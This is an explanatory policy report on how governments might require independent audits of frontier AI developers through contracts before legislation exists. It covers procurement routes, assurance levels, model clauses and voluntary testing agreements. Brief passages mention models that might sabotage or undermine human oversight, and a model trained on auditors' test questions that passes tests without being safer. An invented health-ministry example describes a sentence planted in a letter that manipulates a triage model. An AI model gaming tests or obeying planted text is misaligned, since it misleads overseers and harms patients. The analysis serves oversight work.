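# Audit conditions in government deals with AI companies before legislation exists

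## How governments do business with AI developers, and what an audit involves

An audit condition is a contract term, or a rule about who may bid, that requires a supplier to accept an audit as part of a government deal. The relevant suppliers are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Governments are already large customers. In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded those three companies and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. But no federal statute requires any of the four to let an outsider check how it manages the risks of its models.

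Some people would close that gap through the deals themselves. Others put more trust in voluntary testing, want public contracts to stay close to ordinary commercial terms, or think that only a legislature should impose such duties. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how governments buy AI, because some kinds of deal leave much more room for an audit clause than others. It also helps to define "audit", since people use the word for several different activities.

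### The forms a deal can take

US federal purchasing runs mostly under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook with standard clauses and dispute procedures. The FAR contains no single route for buying AI. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, describes the main routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. Her central point is that the route largely determines whose terms the two sides start from.

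The most common route is a commercial purchase. Under Part 12 of the FAR, an agency buys what a company already sells to other customers and has little power to add requirements that are not customary in the market. The vendor's terms, including its acceptable use policy, therefore apply by default. An agency can ask for more, but the company has to agree and will often want something in return. Audits of a developer's safety practices are far from customary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the full form of auditing they propose did not yet exist in the industry.

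Many agencies never buy AI separately. They add Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini to office software they already license, and the existing agreement covers the AI. An agency would have to reopen the entire enterprise deal to add an audit right, so the default commercial terms usually stay in place. If the software seller gets its model from another company, the deal would also have to extend the audit duty to that supplier, which contract lawyers call a flow-down.

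US federal agencies can order from a central catalogue under master agreements that the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates with vendors on behalf of the whole government. An ordering agency has limited authority to change those agreements, so a single department has almost no room to add an audit right. GSA has more room, and any audit right it negotiated would cover every agency that orders under the agreement. Framework agreements in Britain and the European Union work in much the same way.

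Under the FAR, agencies have the most latitude in a negotiated Part 15 contract. They can bargain for their own terms on data, transparency and governance, and can easily include an audit right. But Part 15 purchases are slow and heavy on procedure, so agencies tend to avoid them for fast-moving AI products, and the Defense Department's leadership has pushed for rapid commercial buying instead.

Other transaction agreements fall outside the FAR. Agencies use them for research, prototypes and some production, and the Defense Department used them for its 2025 awards to the four developers. Regulation sets no default terms, so the parties negotiate their own. An agency can therefore include an audit right, though it has no standard clause to work from, and a company can include restrictions on the government.

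In a commissioning deal, the government pays for, hosts or supports the development of a system rather than buying a finished product. It might fund a prototype, offer a site for a data centre or provide computing time. The default terms depend on the legal instrument, which is often an other transaction agreement for a prototype and may be a lease for a site or a grant for computing time. Because the developer has no standard licence for a system that doesn't exist yet, the government may well have more say over the first draft of the contract than it has when it buys software, but the contract will include an audit right only if somebody asks for one.

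In a testing agreement, a developer lets a government body evaluate its models without any purchase, usually before release and usually without a legal duty to do so. In the United States that body is normally the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to build a voluntary framework of this kind. According to Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release, and the order cannot be read as creating compulsory licensing. The two sides negotiate the terms, and the developer can decline. The government can still get deeper access than a customer would. Brundage and colleagues found a small but growing number of cases in which government institutes had seen a model's written-out reasoning or a company's internal documents.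 In principle, the parties could extend such an agreement to cover the company as well as its models, if the company were willing.

Tillipman was writing about a dispute over a company's limits on the government. The Pentagon had insisted on using Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, Anthropic insisted on two exceptions (mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons), and the president told federal agencies to stop using its products. She regards a vendor's restrictions on its customer as ordinary procurement law. She thinks the more serious failure is that buying methods built for speed and commercial terms make it hard for the government to obtain the audit rights and transparency it needs. Her argument is based on how the rules are designed. She does not count the agencies that asked for an audit right and failed to get one, so how often developers refuse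 remains an open question.

### What counts as an audit

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term for the ways outsiders test, audit or verify AI systems. The term is too broad for a contract. A clause that required "independent assessment" would not specify whether the outsider examines a model or the company that developed it.

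An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can write working code to exploit a software flaw or whether it deceives its users. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, and it relies on information that the public cannot see. Under the definition by Brundage and colleagues, a group of more than forty researchers, auditors verify particular claims by the company, such as how much computing power a training run used. They also evaluate its systems and practices against its own safety policies, the applicable rules and good industry practice. An audit normally includes model evaluations, but it also covers who decides on a release, how the company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and what happens after an incident.

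The difference matters because an evaluation can be accurate about a model and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways of making it. A developer runs many models at once, including internal research versions and versions built for particular customers, and a good result for the flagship product is weak evidence about the rest. This is especially relevant to government buyers because the version made for an agency may have different safeguards from the one on public sale. A company can also change a model's risks over time without altering the model itself, by connecting a new tool or loosening a filter. Components that are safe on their own may be unsafe when combined. And a company may defend its public product well but its training systems poorly, in which case a thief who copies the weights can run the model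 without any of the safeguards that the evaluators tested.

Self-attestation is a company's own statement that it meets a requirement. It costs little, and a government can collect it from hundreds of suppliers, but no independent party has checked it. Several frontier AI laws start from such statements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as one that trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies have the power to verify what the companies claim. Self-attestation is not sharply separate from auditing, because auditors in the lightest kind of engagement also take much of what the company tells them at face value.

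The last of these activities is the oldest and has nothing to do with AI. US contracts have long given the government a right to inspect a contractor's financial records, chiefly where the price depends on the contractor's costs. Government auditors use it to check that those costs are real and charged to the right contract. Procurement lawyers often mean this right when they say "audit rights". It lets officials read invoices and timesheets, but it would not normally let them test an unreleased model or interview the staff who approved its release, so a government that wants those things has to ask for them separately.

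### How deep an audit can go

Two audits of the same developer can establish very different things. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make these differences clear. Each level sets what auditors may see and how long they have, which determines what kinds of mistake or deceit they could still miss.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Typical access | What auditors could still miss | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
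|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model through its programming interface (API), with safety filters on or off; the model's reasoning text; written statements by the company and a few internal documents | Gaps between paperwork and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now, with early pilots complete |
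| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, release decisions and past incidents; staff interviews | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and protection of trade secrets |
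| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; collusion; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with significant investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; physical checks of hardware; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Evasion techniques that even well-resourced designers do not know | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with significant investment |

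AAL-1 is the highest level that audits currently reach. One of the few examples that Brundage and colleagues accept is a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, carried out by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A typical finding at this level would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's internal tests, ask staff how decisions are made in practice, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, so they no longer rely mainly on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

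Brundage and colleagues did not consider the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, feasible when they wrote. AAL-3 requires a reliable account of everything a company does with its computers, and funding from someone other than the audited company. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties and assumes that the developer is actively trying to cheat and has plenty of resources to do so. The tools for this, such as chips that can prove what software they ran, are not mature, and they expect that governments would probably have to take part.

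The paper's dates and prices call for some caution. Several contributors work at organisations that carry out assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and the paper presents its costs as loose estimates "with very high uncertainty". The orders of magnitude are still informative. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would come to half a per cent of a $200 million agreement, which is hardly prohibitive, but it would cost far more than a small software order.

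A government that buys the product as an ordinary customer does not get the access needed for even an AAL-1 audit, because customers cannot switch off the safety filters or compare unreleased versions. The 30 days in the executive order would be long enough for many AAL-1 exercises but too short for anything at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit. If a contract required "an independent audit" without naming a level, a developer might be able to satisfy it with a few weeks of testing and its own assurances. AAL-1 findings also go out of date quickly, so a government would learn little from an audit at signing about the models that the company delivers in the contract's second year.

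### Which audit duties are already law

At the beginning of December 2026 no US federal statute required an audit of a frontier developer, so any audit term in a federal deal comes before legislation. The FRONTIER Act, which deals with third-party audits, was still a bill in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The accord on internal controls and audits that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), although the signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Illinois has a statute that requires a yearly independent audit, but only from 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois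 Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), so a contract could still require an audit before the statute does. California's law, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require disclosure and incident reports but not audits. California has also passed laws to set standards for AI auditors and register them, described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), but these do not oblige a developer to hire one. The phrase "before legislation" fits least well in the European Union, where the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to general-purpose models and fine their providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers let the Commission investigate and evaluate models when it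 sees cause, but European law still does not require developers to commission regular independent audits of themselves.

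## The case for making audits a condition of government contracts

Supporters of audit conditions base their case on a government's freedom to decide what it buys, and from whom, without a new law. Even if no statute requires a frontier developer to admit an independent auditor, an agency can refuse to buy from a developer that keeps auditors out, starting with its next contract.

American states have made little use of this freedom. In *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari examined AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as standard boilerplate. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability, though some of the contracts run for a decade or more. These figures are shares of provisions and don't measure how many contracts lacked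 an audit right. Kim and Kesari still regard contract language as a cheap and politically feasible way to govern AI without new AI legislation, and they want states to require a standard fact sheet from every vendor before an award or renewal. The fact sheet would rely on vendors' own statements, and the proposals for frontier developers go much further.

### What supporters propose

In *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government set minimum standards for frontier developers that receive its contracts. Preferably, the government would do this through the FAR so that all agencies would apply the same standards. These included risk assessments before training and release, strong cybersecurity and an independent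 audit function inside the company. The three described the approach as a potential "middle ground between voluntary and mandatory standards", and also wanted Congress to create a regulator and a licensing regime.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposed a tougher version in a letter to President Trump on 11 May 2026. The group's president, Brad Carson, argued that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack capabilities, had made frontier AI too important to national security to leave to developers' discretion. His proposal would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the previous twelve months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. Affiliated companies would count together, so that a developer could not avoid coverage by splitting itself up.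 Carson preferred to set thresholds by company rather than by model because a system's abilities now depend partly on the software and computing power around the model, and a definition based on the model alone would soon be out of date.

A company above either threshold would be eligible for federal contracts only if it had completed an evaluation before deployment and received clearance for release. CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would develop the methods. *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, a Reuters report by Godoy, summarised the condition as a review that companies would have to pass, so taking part would not be enough. The tests would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Carson suggested further areas, including AI systems that undermine human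 oversight and the high-impact use of models inside the company that built them.

Strictly speaking, this is an evaluation condition, because a model could be approved without anyone having checked how its developer protects the weights or decides on releases. Requiring approval would also give the government more power than an audit does, since an auditor reports findings and does not normally decide whether a product may go on sale. Elsewhere in the letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation came closer to auditing when it asked the Commerce Department to explore how a market for third-party verification could develop. It also wanted developers to report serious incidents, whether or not the model had been released. The group foresaw a conflict of interest peculiar to this approach, since an agency might review a company's model while in a dispute with the same company over a contract.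 It proposed that reviewers from that agency be made to step aside. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows that this is a practical concern.

Carson did not expect contract conditions to last on their own. He called the executive order then in preparation a necessary first step, but warned that the next administration could easily reverse it. He asked Congress to make the whole arrangement permanent by statute and to create an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties.

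Brundage and colleagues recommend full audits. They expect business customers and insurers to create some demand for auditing, but not enough, because some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, sell almost nothing to businesses, and others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. A direct legal mandate would close that gap but could burden innovators without a matching gain in safety. Government purchasing is a middle option between market demand and a mandate. Before buying AI services for a high-stakes sector such as health or defence, an agency would require an audit and specify the risks it must cover, the level of assurance and the auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments require frontier suppliers to carry explicit insurance for AI-related harm.

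The case for audit conditions depends heavily on whether government contracts would increase the supply of auditors. Auditors need paid work before they can train people and settle their methods, and these contracts could provide some of it before a law requires audits. Findings from the first audits could then inform rules for everyone else. Buyers should limit what they ask for at the start because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, demands beyond what auditors can deliver encourage corner-cutting. A contract that required AAL-3 today would probably result in an AAL-1 audit labeled as AAL-3.

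Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, bases her case mainly on timing in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). Engineers choose the training data, software architecture and testing methods early in a project, and those choices are hard to change later. A buyer that states its requirements in the tender can still influence them. She describes procurement as "an interim measure ahead of binding rules", and as a lasting way to settle operational details that general regulation cannot reach. Her argument fits weapons better than chatbots, because a frontier developer has usually finished a general-purpose model for the mass market before any ministry writes its tender. The early influence she describes is therefore most likely in commissioning deals and in versions built specially for government.

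There is also a historical argument. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) treats the contract as a step between a company's voluntary publication of its safety decisions and a law. It examines fifty older mechanisms of control and finds that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Banking supervision, for instance, began as an agreement among the banks being supervised, and a statute later made it binding. This history makes it plausible that a contract term could lead to broader rules, but it doesn't show how often such terms have failed to do so, which a government would need to know before relying on one.

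The same supporters concede that a purchasing rule cannot apply to a developer that sells nothing to the government, but they argue that a condition introduced in one contract can spread beyond it.

### How a condition spreads

Tillipman (2026) argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that agencies could use ordinary purchasing decisions to make participation in the June 2026 executive order's voluntary testing framework a condition of federal business. She criticizes this practice, but an audit condition could spread the same way.

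An audit condition would probably begin as a discriminator, an optional feature that improves a bidder's score. Suppose an agency marks bids out of 100 and reserves ten points for independent assurance. A developer that refuses audits may still bid, but it has to beat an audited rival by up to ten points on price and performance. A developer that expects to enter twenty such competitions has good reason to get the audit once and use it in all of them. Tillipman thinks a discriminator is often more powerful at first than a formal requirement, because companies change their behaviour before anyone announces a mandate.

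Agencies have their own reasons to reward such a credential. Most purchasing teams lack the expertise and test facilities to judge a frontier model, and no official wants to be blamed for choosing one that causes a major cyber incident. A certificate from a central body gives them an assessment to cite if their choice is questioned. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the GSA platform where federal agencies test and adopt AI tools.

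The agency can then turn the discriminator into a floor, which a bidder must meet to be eligible. This becomes easier as more companies obtain the credential, because the requirement excludes fewer bidders. By May 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI all had testing agreements with CAISI, so a floor requiring only model testing would exclude few leading American developers. A floor requiring a company-wide audit could exclude most of them today, which is a reason to start with points. Allenhöfer, in the Lieber Institute article, would use both from the beginning. Compliance with the law of armed conflict would be a floor, broken down into criteria that officials can verify, while explainability, robustness and auditability would earn points.

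A president can speed up the change. After an executive order against what the administration called "woke AI", the White House budget office issued guidance to agencies, and the Department of Energy told its contracting officers to insert a matching clause. The department treated compliance as material to contract award and payment and warned that a breach could lead to termination. Tillipman uses the episode to show how quickly federal AI policy can become a contract requirement without a new statute. The episode is encouraging for supporters of audit conditions but should also make them uneasy, because any administration can use the same process for its own priorities. US rules on cloud security and contractor cybersecurity became binding in a similar way over a longer period.

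Flow-down clauses extend the audit condition to companies that have no direct contract with the government. The Energy Department's clause binds subcontractors at every tier. Even without such wording, a main contractor has a motive to pass its duties on. It certifies to the government that it has met the contract's requirements, and under the False Claims Act a contractor that knowingly seeks payment on false statements is liable for up to three times the government's loss. If that certification depends on a model supplier, the contractor will want the supplier's cooperation in writing. For this reason, Tillipman expects audit cooperation to appear in subcontracts, reseller agreements and developers' terms for paid access to their models. But a small software firm might be unable to win such terms from a frontier developer, which may not need its business.

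Purchasing standards can also affect products that the government never buys. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act required US agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products conformed, other large buyers began to ask for the same documents, and many vendors found it cheaper to make every product accessible than to maintain a separate federal line. Congress wrote this requirement into law, so it is evidence of the market effect of a purchasing standard but not of what agencies can achieve without legislation. The effects of a company audit might spread more easily, because a vendor could make a separate accessible version for the government but couldn't assign separate release managers to federal customers and hide the others from the auditor.

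### A model audit clause

A buyer who wants such a condition can start from existing standard clauses. In September 2023, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published a set for AI contracts. The European Commission's *EU model contractual AI clauses* offered them for voluntary use while the EU's AI Act was still under negotiation, so they are a close precedent for contract terms that come before a statute. After the act passed, the group revised the clauses and added a lighter version and a commentary, according to the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*. They remain non-binding, according to Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*.

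Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published the second version of its own model clauses on 17 March 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Australia’s model clauses provide framework for AI procurement*. The clauses closely follow the country's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, according to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025), so in Australia, too, a contract can impose requirements that are not yet in any statute. The agency also offers a full contract, the *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, for AI that the government rents as a cloud service.

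Officials wrote these documents for agencies that buy an AI system for a particular use. They did not have the oversight of frontier developers in mind. A clause that combined them with the proposals above might read as follows, in plain words:

1. The audit covers the model supplied under this contract, every later version of it, and the developer's company-wide practices for testing, securing and releasing models.
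2. The auditor may test the model with its safety filters on and off, examine internal records and interview staff, to the depth of AAL-2. Highly sensitive material stays on the developer's premises.
3. The government chooses the auditor from a list of approved firms and pays the fee. The developer repays the fee if the audit finds a serious breach.
4. An audit takes place before the service starts and once a year afterwards. The government may order another when the developer replaces the model, materially changes its tools or safeguards, or has a serious incident. The developer gives 90 days' notice of a planned replacement.
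5. The auditor gives the full report to the government and to the developer's board, and publishes a summary of its scope, depth and conclusions.
6. The developer corrects each defect by a date set in the report. Until then the government may stay on the previous version, suspend its use of the model and withhold payment for the affected service. If the developer misses the date, the government may end the contract.
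7. A supplier that did not develop the model obtains the same rights for the government from the company that did.
8. Each duty ends when a statute imposes an equivalent one. Duties that the statute leaves out continue.

The hardest item to agree on is what the audit covers. In the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), the "AI System" includes any new versions of it, and the supplier must run a quality management system that sets out its managers' responsibilities. An audit under those clauses would therefore cover more than the software. But every duty relates to the system the public body buys, so the auditor would have no clear right to ask about an unreleased model that the developer uses only in its own research. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include such internal use. A developer could fairly reply that auditing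 the whole company would be disproportionate for a small order. The buyer might then accept a recent company-wide audit the developer had completed for someone else.

The EU clauses grant surprisingly broad access. The supplier must provide all the information that the public body requires, explain its risk management system, make staff available for interview and open its premises. The interviews alone go beyond the written statements typical of AAL-1. But the clauses give no explicit right to examine the inside of a model or switch off its filters, so a buyer would have to argue that "all information" extends that far. An optional article on explaining individual decisions does cover the source code. The Digital Transformation Agency template has a general audit clause, an optional addition for the seller's records about the AI system, and separate terms on information about the underlying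 model.

When auditors get deep access, both they and the company need some protection. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also want the company to promise not to keep the auditor's test questions or train on them without consent, because a model trained on the questions can pass the next test without being any safer. Both protections could go into an annex.

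Under the EU terms, the public body may carry out the audit itself or appoint and pay an independent auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for the supplier's own costs, unless the audit reveals a breach, and the supplier may not stop work over a dispute about that fee. This removes an auditor's obvious motive to please the company being audited, a problem that Brundage and colleagues take seriously. Under the draft above, developers would bear their own costs. Neither version solves the problem of small contracts. Kim and Kesari analysed more than 600 state AI contracts for the Federation of American Scientists and found a median value of about $1 million, roughly the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit. Agencies would have to share audits, with one report serving every public buyer of the same model. The approved list also does not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend an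 accreditation programme for frontier auditors, and Tillipman favours accredited outside assessors who work to a published method, but until such a scheme is running the government would have to vet the firms itself.

The EU clauses allow an audit once per calendar year, or in relation to a "substantial modification". This means a change that the supplier did not foresee in its initial assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. The definition could lead to disputes about what the supplier foresaw, which the draft avoids by naming the events that trigger an audit. Allenhöfer also wants supply contracts to oblige manufacturers to accept a new review whenever a military system changes beyond a set threshold. The Australian template has incident notification terms for every kind of AI purchase it covers, but its optional clause on new iterations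 appears only in the terms for custom-built systems and products sold with professional services. A department that rents an ordinary commercial model, the type that developers replace most often, would have to add such a clause itself.

The EU text puts the buyer in a strong position on reporting, because the public body writes the report, or has someone write it, and may publish the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would be more cautious with the full report, giving it to the company's board and in some cases its regulators. Other government bodies may get a lightly redacted copy, and the public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed as fair. Each report would state what the auditor did not examine and why, including any refusal of access. The company could correct factual errors before publication, and its objections would go on the record. The draft gives an ordinary purchasing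 agency the full report because the agency has to decide whether to keep using the product.

Under the EU remedy, the report sets a reasonable deadline for correcting defects, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default. The Australian template provides for a "cure plan", a written plan to fix poor performance, and a "circuit breaker" for intervening in the AI system or disconnecting it. Damages are a weaker threat. Unless the parties agree another figure, the template caps each side's liability at three times the contract price, except for wilful wrongdoing, breaches of statute and failures of security or privacy. On a $1 million contract the cap would be $3 million, which is very little to a frontier developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outside evaluators can currently warn or publish but cannot stop anything, and they look to contracts to give an outsider that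 power. The draft does so only in part, because the government can stop its own use of a model but not the developer's sales to other customers.

The EU clauses offer little help with flow-down. The supplier must document any third-party pre-trained systems it used, including the licence terms, but it does not have to secure audit rights against those third parties. The public body would have to add that duty to the main contract. The Australian clauses require sellers to monitor their own supply chains where relevant to the goods or services. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* notes that government contracts tend to contain audit rights, and warns suppliers that they may not currently do this monitoring in an auditable way.

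An audit condition needs an expiry term more than any of these templates does, because a developer will ask why it should pay for two audits once the law requires one. Illinois's yearly audit duty begins in 2028, so a three-year contract signed now would overlap with it. Under the draft, the statutory audit satisfies the contract's condition if it covers the same matters. In practice, the condition probably won't expire completely, judging by the European clauses. The group behind them revised them to match the AI Act when it passed, though it could have withdrawn them.

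### An invented example: the model changes mid-contract

Suppose a health ministry signs a three-year, $12 million contract for software that reads referral letters and suggests how urgently each patient should see a specialist. The seller, a health-software company, builds the product on a frontier developer's model, which it rents through an API. An auditor examines the model and the developer before the ministry starts using the software in January, and the first yearly audit, in May, finds nothing serious. In September the developer announces that it will retire the model and move every customer to its successor.

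Without an audit clause in the contract, the software company can switch models and the ministry may learn of it from the release notes. The ministry could then keep citing the pre-launch report to hospitals, although that report describes a model no longer in use.

The EU clauses would put the ministry in a better position, since the successor counts as part of the same AI system and the supplier's duties continue. The ministry is less certain to get a second audit, because it has already held one this year and must show that the replacement is a substantial modification. If the software company's original assessment mentioned regular model upgrades, the company can argue that it foresaw this one, and the ministry may have to wait until January. Even then, an audit might not achieve much, because the software company can hand over its own files but doesn't have the developer's test logs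 and can't require the developer's staff to sit for interviews.

Under the draft clause, replacing the model triggers an audit, and the software company has already obtained audit rights from the developer. A full AAL-2 audit takes months, so the auditor uses the 90 days' notice to examine the new model and the decision to ship it, and does not repeat the parts of the May audit that cover slower-changing matters, such as who approves releases. If this narrower audit costs about as much as an AAL-1 audit, $300,000 to $600,000, it would add 2.5% to 5% to the contract price. That is tolerable once but expensive if the developer replaces its model every few months, so the ministry would benefit from sharing the work with other public buyers.

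Suppose the auditor finds that the new model reads letters more accurately, but that the developer has loosened a filter, so a sentence planted in a referral letter can now push a patient up the queue. The report gives the developer 30 days to fix this. The ministry stays on the old model and keeps paying in full, because the service still works. The developer restores the filter for health customers, the auditor repeats the relevant tests, and the ministry switches to the new model in December.

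This result depends on the developer keeping the old model running for a customer with whom it has no direct contract. If the software company had promised the ministry continued access without securing it from the developer, the developer would retire the old model on schedule. The ministry could withhold payment only from the software company, which cannot repair the filter, and hospital staff would have to sort the letters by hand. The ministry should therefore read the software company's agreement with the developer before signing its own.

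## The case for voluntary testing agreements

The ministry in that example had no contract with the developer whose model it relied on. A testing agreement avoids this problem because the government deals with the developer directly and doesn't have to buy anything. Supporters think this gives a government better and earlier access than a contract condition would.

The Trump administration broadly takes this view. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the president's AI task force, gave a practical reason in an interview covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He wants a dialogue candid enough to keep the government informed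 at each step without holding developers back.

Much of the case for voluntary testing agreements is that they can let officials test a model before it is for sale. Purchase conditions apply once there is a product to buy, and by then the developer has usually decided that the model is fit for release. Officials who want to know whether a new model can break into computer networks would rather find out a month earlier.

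Voluntary agreements may also make developers more candid. A supplier that admits a fault under an audit clause could lose the contract, or face a claim under the False Claims Act if it had knowingly certified otherwise, so its lawyers have reason to read every request narrowly. Under a testing agreement, engineers can show government testers a problem that nobody understands yet without conceding a breach. The testers can offer help in return, because they know things about foreign hackers and weapons that developers do not. Testing agreements can also cover developers that sell nothing to the government, which purchasing rules cannot.

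Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides what to hand over and can stop at any time. How much this weakness matters depends on what developers have actually handed over.

### The American agreements since 2024

The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. The government therefore had working arrangements with two leading developers about two years before the FRONTIER Act became a bill, and with five before the president signed any order on the subject.

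The agreements cover testing both before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, and testers can measure that ability when the safeguards are off. CAISI can obtain much of the model access needed for what Brundage and colleagues call an AAL-1 audit, but the agreements do not oblige a company to explain how it decides on releases.

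Tillipman notes that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some on models not yet released, so the agreements are in regular use. The count is a weaker guide to how thorough the assessments were, because one might be a week of automated tests and another two months of expert work, and several might cover versions of the same model. It also doesn't measure how often developers changed anything as a result. Outsiders can't easily find out, because officials reportedly told CAISI in June to pause publication of its results.

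CAISI renegotiated the two original agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Supporters can fairly cite this as an advantage of voluntary agreements, since changing a standard clause in the federal contracting rules would have taken far longer. But an administration that lost interest in testing could drop a requirement just as quickly, and so could a developer in the next round of talks.

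### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a second channel alongside CAISI's. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to fix a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model has crossed it, and must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, but does not need their consent.

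Under the voluntary part of the scheme, a developer can ask whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer can also help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The government must in turn accept suitable terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

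The 30-day window comes before the developer's planned release to those trusted partners. Press accounts often place it before the public release, which is later. If a developer gave its partners the model a month before the public, the government could get access two months before the public. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order.

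Companies had considerable influence on the number of days. The May draft allowed up to 90, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it hours beforehand after calls from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and others in the industry. Twelve days later the president signed the version with 30 days. According to Tillipman, the objectors' more serious legal concern was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

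The order addresses that worry by stating that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This disclaimer covers only section 3. Officials keep whatever powers they already hold under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. An agency could still refuse to buy an untested model. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's designation has no remedy under the order itself.

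The White House told Axios that officials had finished the framework on time (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but they did not publish it and instead presented it to a selected group of companies on 4 August. The known details come from people who were briefed, mainly through Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). By their account, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the last two criteria are not clearly defined. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited employee access.

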